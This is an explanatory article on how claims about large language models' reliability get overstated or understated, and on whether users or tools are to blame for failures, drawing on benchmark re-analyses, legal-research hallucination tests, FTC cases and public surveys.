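# Overstated claims about large language models, and who gets blamed when inexperienced users fail with them

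## Background: capability, reliability and the ways a failure can arise

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around LLMs, and people with no technical training use them for office work, homework, medical questions and legal paperwork. One common claim is that people overestimate how reliable LLMs are. Another is that when inexperienced users get bad results, people blame the technology for failures caused by the users' lack of skill.

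The two claims often appear in the same argument, but neither implies the other. The first compares a belief about the tool with the tool's performance. The second concerns attribution, which means assigning the cause of a failure, or the blame for it, to the user, the model, the product's design or the organisation. Suppose an office manager believes a model never makes mistakes when summarising contracts, but it gets one in twenty wrong. A clerk uploads the wrong contract, the model summarises it accurately, and the manager blames the model. The manager has overrated the tool and blamed it unfairly.

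Overclaiming means saying that a model can do more than the evidence shows, and underclaiming means saying that it can do less. People can also blame a user for a fault in a product's design.

### Models, chatbots and agents

LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the process in stages. During pretraining, the model computes a probability for each possible next token in a sequence, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve those predictions. Developers then train the weights further on examples of good responses and on human ratings. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. To answer a request, the model picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

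An answer is one sample from many possible answers, so two people who send identical words can get different replies. A developer can remove most of that randomness by having the system always pick the most probable token. Rewording a request can still change the answer, because the probabilities depend on the exact text. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are different inputs even though a customer means the same thing by both.

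A chatbot is an LLM inside a product that adds standing instructions, a conversation history, filters and sometimes a search function. An agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it act (edit files, send email, change a server) as well as answer. The agent's software runs some of the model's output as commands and includes the results in the next request. These additions can matter as much as the model. Lin cites a system that gave an older OpenAI model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about what "the AI" can do is therefore incomplete unless it names the product, the tools and the settings.

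Lin describes six misconceptions, which include both underestimates and overestimates of LLMs. The six are that LLMs are only autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they merely memorise their training text, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core, and that they think like humans (or understand nothing at all). Lin argues that each starts from something true. For example, models do predict the next token, but that does not mean a product built on one can only do trivial things. Lin makes a conceptual argument and does not count how many people hold each view.

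### Why capability is not reliability

Capability is what a model can do when the task is presented well. Reliability is how often it gives correct results in actual use, across different tasks and users. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually with one wording for each.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, generated paraphrases, discarded those that changed the meaning, and switched off random sampling. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. One small model, Qwen 3 1.7B, had exactly the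 same overall accuracy on one factual benchmark whether it was scored on the original wording or by the most common grade, even though 23% of its grades changed, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one wording, and those it got right in every wording. They call the difference the reliability gap. Some of the first count may be due to luck, since more attempts give more chances to guess correctly. The gap still helps explain why skill might matter, because an experienced user may find a wording that works, or recognise a bad answer and ask again. A novice who does not know the subject cannot easily tell which wording produced the correct answer.

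All 13 models in that study are old by late-2026 standards (the OpenAI ones run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1), and the larger ones were steadier. Results for newer models are mixed. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested four equivalent wordings and found near-perfect agreement for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 (0.964 and 0.947, where 1 is perfect), while weaker open models varied widely. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models did when researchers altered words or added context. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' overall behaviour across 262 reworded prompts. That result is reassuring only about averages, which were also fairly stable in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

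*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), is the fullest comparison for agents. They borrowed four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering: whether a system behaves the same way when run again, whether it copes with rewording and broken tools, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, and ran each task five times.

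Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most coped well with injected technical faults, but many still had trouble when an instruction was rephrased, though the newest did modestly better. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their results better. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, so it is weak evidence about any particular workplace.

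Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time, but one always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while the other succeeds nine times in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. On this measure, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A user can learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but any of the second agent's results might be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone, because no human checks the output before it takes effect.

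Checking a model's output depends on knowing when to doubt it. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "80% sure" is right about 80% of the time. The term applies both to a model's stated confidence and to a person's confidence in the model. A hallucination is false content that a model states as fact, such as an invented court case. It is a calibration problem as well as an error, because the false statement sounds as sure as a true one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue on these grounds that trust needs reliability as well as capability.

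### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers had a vocabulary for people's mistakes with automation long before LLMs. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines four terms, two of which are *use* and *misuse*. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which with an LLM means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. A lawyer who files an invented citation without looking it up has misused the tool in this sense. The term does not imply malice, and writing a scam email with a chatbot is a separate problem.

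*Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say it is commonly caused by false alarms, which designers produce when they ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a fault, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each true one and will soon start ignoring them all. Something similar can happen to a person who tried a poor model in 2023, caught it inventing facts and never went back.

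*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people involved. For example, a company might replace its help desk with a chatbot and give customers no way to reach a human. According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This complicates the second claim, since behaviour that looks like a novice's lack of skill may be the predictable result of a designer's or manager's decision.

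### Three senses of "the user's fault"

Someone who calls a failure the user's fault may mean that the user caused it, deserves blame for it, or is legally liable for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to set out conditions for each.

The causal sense is the easiest to satisfy. An action is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. A vague question, a weak model and a missing warning can all be causes of the same bad answer.

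Moral blame also requires that the user could have acted otherwise and foreseen the consequences, and that they fell short of a duty or of a reasonable standard of care. If a seller has told a novice that the tool is dependable, the novice has less reason to expect an error, so their failure to check is easier to excuse.

Legal responsibility depends on the applicable law. In common-law countries, a negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Other rules can make an employer liable for an employee's wrong. Legal responsibility can also differ greatly from causal contribution. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a British asbestos case in which exposure at work had raised the claimant's risk of disease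 by only about 18%, but the Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to that exposure.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause an outcome but cannot be morally or legally responsible for it. On this view, calling a failure "the AI's fault" only identifies its cause. Any blame must go to the people and firms that built, sold or deployed the system, though in practice the nearest human operator may be blamed instead.

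### Changing the user or changing the tool

We can test whether the user or the tool caused a failure by changing each in turn, while keeping the other the same, and seeing which change prevents the failure. The following success rates are invented.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 70% |
| Expert | 70% | 75% |

The novice with the weak model falls 45 points short of the expert with the strong one. Replacing the novice with an expert raises success by 40 points, which suggests that skill was the problem. Giving the novice the strong model also raises success by 40 points, which suggests that the tool was the problem. Both explanations are correct, but the two gains add up to 80 points, more than the whole gap, so there is no unique way to divide the failure between user and tool.

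Skill and the model have definite shares of the improvement only when their effects are additive. If the expert had reached 45% with the weak model and the novice 60% with the strong one, skill would be worth 15 points and the model 30, whichever changed first. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) opens with an additive case from physics, a particle accelerated by gravity and electricity, where separate laws give the size of each force.

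Lung cancer is a real case in which the effects of two causes do not add. In the figures that Luo and colleagues use, it struck 0.12% of workers with neither exposure, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% of those with both. For a worker with both exposures, removing smoking would cut the risk by about 85%, and removing asbestos would cut it by about 79%. These shares total 164%. Luo and colleagues get shares that total 100% by dividing responsibility equally where both causes played a part. This assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking, about 46% to asbestos and the rest to background risk. The same rule applied to the invented table gives user and tool 22.5 points each. The rule is a defensible convention, but it is a choice that the success rates alone do not determine.

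A manager may not need to divide the blame. In the invented table, either remedy works, and once the firm has paid for one, the other adds only five points. Real figures may look different. "Changing the user" can mean giving the person either more knowledge of the subject or more AI fluency, which is skill in using AI systems (refining requests, checking answers).

A third thing to change is the workflow. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points above doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources, an improvement Lin credits to the new workflow.

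### What each kind of evidence can answer

The most direct evidence on the first claim comes from tests that compare what a company or researcher published with what a named model did. Surveys record what people believe about LLMs, but showing that a belief is an overestimate requires a measure of performance. Experiments provide that measure by asking people to judge answers whose accuracy the researchers already know.

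For the second claim, randomised trials come closest to the comparison in the table. They can show what happens when ordinary people get a capable model, as an Oxford trial did with medical questions. Records of real conversations show what skilled and unskilled users do differently. They can also reveal invisible failures, in which a conversation misses the user's goal without the user giving any sign of noticing. But people in these records choose their own tasks and tools, so a difference in results may not come from skill. Studies of blame identify whom people hold responsible, who may not be whoever caused the failure. Incident reports prove that a kind of failure happens and often reveal the decisions that led to it, but they can't show how often it happens because nobody reports the uneventful cases. Court and regulator decisions settle who is responsible for a loss under a particular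 law.

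## Published claims checked against tests

Outsiders can check a company's claims about its model by repeating the company's test or by trying the product on the work buyers want it for. Both methods have exposed overstated claims, including some based on accurate scores from real tests.

### How a real score becomes an overclaim

A developer that runs many tests can publicise the most flattering result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's scores on various academic and professional exams. The score that made headlines was 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in much of the United States. OpenAI placed that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that GPT-4 did much worse on other exams that involve writing. It reached about the 54th percentile on the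 writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and between the 8th and 22nd on an advanced high-school exam in English literature. OpenAI published those scores too, but it put the bar exam result in the first paragraph of its GPT-4 research page.

A percentile also depends on the comparison group. The 90th-percentile figure matches a chart for people who sat the bar exam in February, most of whom were retaking it after failing. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among people who sat it in July.

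A third problem is contamination, where a model sees the test questions or their answers during training. Contamination is confirmed for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination inflates scores and faulty grading lowers them, so the published numbers could have been too high or too low. The researchers who ran the bar exam test said there was no contamination, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody outside OpenAI can verify that.

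Exam scores can be a poor measure of how well a model would do a job, though people use them that way. High scores on medical licensing questions, for example, have failed to predict how ordinary users fare with the same models. In law, GPT-4 answered about 76% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, but a research product sold to lawyers in 2024, which appears to have run on GPT-4, answered only 42% of a set of legal research questions accurately. The tasks and grading differed, and a buyer who knew only the bar exam score would have had little idea how the product would do on legal research.

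### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam is half multiple choice, with 200 questions, and half written, with six essays and two practical exercises. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report gave no source for its figure. The figure most likely comes from a footnote in a draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam for OpenAI. The footnote cites a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" but doesn't identify the administration. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in the February 2019 chart.

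Martínez first used the Illinois chart for July, which put the score at the 68th percentile. But about 23% of July test-takers nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking it for the first time. Nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time scores, so Martínez assumed a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the official first-time average, 287.6. Martínez calculated the curve's width, or standard deviation, as *σ* = (*x* − *μ*)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average and *z* is how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the average, given the share of people who fail. The pass mark and pass rate came from New York, which has the most candidates.

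On that curve, GPT-4's score beats about 62% of first-time takers. The curve also implies that about 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-timers, then, GPT-4 beats 62, of whom 31 failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, which is the figure in the detailed table for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
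|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on the assumed curve, but the July row does not, and it is enough to refute the 90th-percentile claim. The written half of the exam matters most for anyone thinking of using GPT-4 as a lawyer, because writing is closer to lawyers' daily work. GPT-4 did worse on that half than about 85% of the people who went on to qualify.

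Martínez also reran the multiple-choice section 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. The written score of 140 out of 200 is less certain. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. They also did not report using the official marking guide or having been trained as bar examiners. However, independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave marks at least as high as theirs. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

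One of Martínez's experiments is relevant to the claim about unskilled users. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given careful instructions and several worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, the first score is at about the 48th percentile and the second at about the 82nd. The prompt therefore made a large difference to GPT-4's rank, although both scores would have counted as good.

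According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, is much better supported, because the score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. Martínez accepts this and notes that the improvement over GPT-3.5 is still impressive on the corrected figures, which put GPT-3.5 in the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and GPT-4 in the 62nd.

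Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the 90th-percentile figure, and Martínez worried that lawyers and members of the public would rely on GPT-4 for legal work it could not do. The re-analysis does not test whether they did. Researchers would have to ask people to find out whether the public believed the claim.

### Legal research products sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers began selling research tools built on LLMs and told lawyers these tools had largely solved the problem of invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product did not make up facts, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

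That method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first searches a database for documents that seem relevant, then passes them to the LLM along with the question, so that the model can answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. But the search may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misread a relevant case that is still good law.

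*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of these products. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption about the law.

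The team submitted the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. The team tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access and allowed it only after the first results came out.

Lawyers on the team graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

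| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so RAG seems to have helped. The team had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, though, which may have made it more likely to guess. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the last column is about as low as Lexis+ AI's mostly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45% for each of the other two tools.

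Some of the errors would have been obvious to a lawyer. An answer from Westlaw's tool had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Other errors were much harder to catch, because the tool cited a real case but gave the opposite of what the court decided. A reader has to open the case and understand it to notice. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases, but Magesh and colleagues argue that errors about real cases may be more dangerous, since a quick search exposes an invented one.

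A lawyer pays for a research tool to get correct answers, and would reasonably have read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement as a promise of them. The companies could say that they promised something narrower than what Magesh and colleagues tested, and LexisNexis later said that it was promising real citations, not perfection. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case by a different judge. That citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the link worked.

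The team deliberately included questions they expected to be hard for an LLM, so these error rates may not match what a lawyer would have seen in ordinary work. But the tools also hallucinated often on the general research questions. Accuracy was highest on questions with a mistaken assumption, the kind a person without legal training might ask, although only for those questions the graders also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

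LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. The figures therefore describe products of spring 2024 and can't be used as error rates for legal research tools in late 2026. The output of newer models still needs checking, because in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents' accuracy rose much faster than their reliability up to mid-2026.

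### The Erdős problems, and mathematics a year later

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as solved or open. On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He explained that it had "solved" one of the problems by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years before. As eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts, the mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had done this for ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. After that, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

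Weil's post mistakenly described problems "listed as open" as "unsolved". Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), that "open" on the site means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

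Some of the criticism was also overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck had said plainly in his first post that the solution was 20 years old. The model also found ten papers that the list's maintainer didn't know about, which is useful for a research tool even if it isn't a mathematical discovery.

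Within seven months of the episode, an LLM had done original mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled an 80-year-old problem with a disproof. This time the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one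 sphere*).

Benchmark scores rose just as fast. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. It has since announced a benchmark based on the Erdős problems themselves. At the time of the announcement, 652 of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site were unsolved.

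Weil's post is still false, because GPT-5 had not solved those ten problems in October 2025, and a later model's success does not change that. This time, a computer had checked the key proofs in both the Navier–Stokes and the Poincaré work, so readers did not have to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Proof checking cannot establish whether an idea is new, however, which is what Weil got wrong. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

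### False advertising cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it expects companies to have evidence for a performance claim when they make it. Several of its cases concern products sold as AI.

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check its legal features. The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing the service to a real lawyer unless it had evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

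The Workado case is closer to the audits above because someone had tested the product. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, about the same as a coin toss. It alleged that Workado's model worked well only on academic writing, although the company had told customers that the model also drew on blog posts and Wikipedia. The final order did not ban the tool, but it required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim, keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years.

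In 2026 the FTC settled with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the complaint, as summarised in DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the tool did not exist and the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the firms to pay a total of $930,000. DLA Piper counts this as the FTC's thirteenth case of "AI-washing", or exaggerated AI marketing, since 2024. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses, so naive consumers are not the only targets.

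Large headline penalties can also overstate what a company will pay. Air AI, which sold conversational AI and business opportunities to entrepreneurs, settled charges that it had made false promises about earnings and refunds and misrepresented how well its services performed. The order included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay $50,000. CFO Dive reported that the FTC suspended most of the judgment because they could not pay it.

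These cases are limited evidence about LLMs. They ended in settlements, so no court weighed the FTC's allegations against a full defence, and the Cox case was about a tool that did not exist rather than a model less reliable than its maker says. However, the FTC has begun to address reliability directly. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026. Under it, a wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself deceptive, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. A firm that designs its system to pursue goals its users would not expect must say so clearly, and a line in the terms of service is not enough.

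The FTC has also become less willing to blame a tool for what its users might do. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service whose subscribers could generate fake customer reviews. According to DiResta, the agency explained that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material, or knew or had reason to know its users would break the law with the tool.

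### Is underclaiming also dangerous?

Bowman (2022) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that playing down what LLMs can do in response to overclaims is a mistake that does its own harm. Researchers who dislike hype often describe the failures of language models in ways that make the technology look weaker than it is, commonly by citing an old failure as if it applied to current systems. One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage fooled question-answering programs. Other researchers kept citing the result as a fact about the field after much better programs had replaced the ones in the study.

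Bowman gives two reasons why this matters. People who hear that a system can't do something, and then watch it do it, will be less likely to believe the same researchers when they warn about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. And if experts keep telling governments and the public that the technology barely works, they won't prepare for the effects of systems that work very well. The second reason looks stronger now than it did in 2022, given how quickly the mathematics results made the mockery of October 2025 out of date. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, also warns that underclaiming could lead public bodies to miss chances to use LLMs to help people take part in political debate, for example by rewriting official documents in plain language.

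Critics of hype can fairly reply that the two errors do not have equal backing. A company launching a model has billions of dollars at stake, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to advertise. Its critics have far less money and often, as Magesh and colleagues found with Westlaw, no access to the product. If outsiders relax their scepticism, the company's claims are likely to go uncorrected. It is also fair to expect the party making a claim to prove it, as the FTC does with advertisers. Evidence that models are improving quickly does not show that a particular product does what its seller says; Lexis+ AI, for example, was wrong about one time in six.

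This reply justifies demanding evidence from companies, but not making unsupported claims about the limits of LLMs. In 2024, it was reasonable to say of legal research products that "nobody has shown that this tool is safe to use without a lawyer." The claim that "LLMs cannot do legal research" would have needed its own evidence, and Lexis+ AI's accurate answers to 65% of questions already counted against it.

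Whether it is worse to overstate or understate what models can do depends on the decision. A law firm that believes an inflated accuracy figure may file a brief that gets the law backwards, so it should worry more about overstatement. A government deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks has more to lose by relying on a list of things models could not do two years ago.

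## Surveys of what the public believes about language models

A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may not believe it, so surveys are needed to find out what people believe. Pollsters have mostly asked how "AI" or "chatbots" in general work, whether their answers are trustworthy and whether people check them. Most of these surveys cover adults in the United States.

### What people think happens when they ask a question

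In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, re-analysed their published data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what the AI does with a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that the AI guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

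People who think an LLM looks up its answers in a database have good reason to expect it to be reliable. Somebody put each database entry there in advance and may have checked it, the same query returns the same entry each time, and a search for something that isn't there returns nothing. People who believe this would therefore take any answer as a sign that a record exists. But an LLM can answer without one. If no court has ever decided the case a lawyer needs, the model may invent one.

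The belief that chatbots give prewritten replies is harder to interpret. It could make people trust the answers, because they would assume a company's staff had approved each one, but it could also make them expect the chatbot to fail at anything the staff did not foresee.

Mishra argues that the database belief leads to unwarranted trust, but gives no figures on whether people who hold it trust chatbots more. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the Ad Council, provides some anecdotal support. One respondent never checked results because AI tools "provide responses from existing data available on the web". Another trusted a chatbot because "it has access to the entire internet".

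ChatGPT's design may encourage the mistake. A human factors engineer argued in Fortune (2023) that its search-box interface misleads users about how it works, and that engineers should never blame the user. The engineer also wrote that ChatGPT never looks anything up, which is out of date for chatbots with a search function. For those chatbots, the database answer is partly right, though the model still writes the reply and can misread what it finds, as the legal research tools did. The answer scored as correct is also incomplete. Lin lists the idea that LLMs are only autocomplete among the common misconceptions, so a person could answer this question correctly and still underestimate LLMs.

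Searchlight also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew, while 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it gets overwhelmed by too many questions. The question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Three months earlier, Kelley and colleagues had asked 1,503 US adults how often generative AI makes mistakes, and 70% said at least sometimes, while 2% said never.

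People who use AI every day do not seem to know much more about it than adults in general, though they are more confident that they understand it. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an average score of 48%, about what coin tosses would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". But the figures would look the same if confident people had taken up AI sooner.

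### Who uses chatbots, and why others do not

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots and about a quarter of all adults use one every day. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew worded that question differently. The share who had heard nothing about chatbots fell from 28% to 13% over the same period.

Among users, 86% search for information with a chatbot and 42% get medical advice from one. Pew also found that 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 46% were somewhat confident, and 16% were not too confident or not at all confident. Few users would therefore see themselves as the unskilled people described in the claim about misplaced blame.

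Pew asked the 2,502 people who don't use chatbots how far each of five reasons explained it.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Worried about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others will judge me | 3% | 11% |

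About half of the population doesn't use chatbots, so roughly 23% of all adults are non-users for whom distrust of chatbots' accuracy is a major reason. These people are unlikely to overestimate how reliable LLMs are. Some may be making the opposite mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, but a person who avoids chatbots for fear of bad medical advice may have judged the risk correctly.

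In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read LLMs' answers in these summaries without using a chatbot.

### Trust in answers, in companies and in AI's effects on society

Press reports often do not separate different kinds of distrust in AI. The Next Web (2026) summarised the Pew survey by contrasting the 49% of adults who use chatbots with three measures of pessimism: 40% expect AI to harm society, 67% doubt that the government can regulate it well, and 59% doubt that companies will handle it responsibly. None of these three figures measures whether people think a chatbot's answers are correct. A bookkeeper might find a chatbot's tax answers accurate and therefore expect AI to be bad for bookkeepers.

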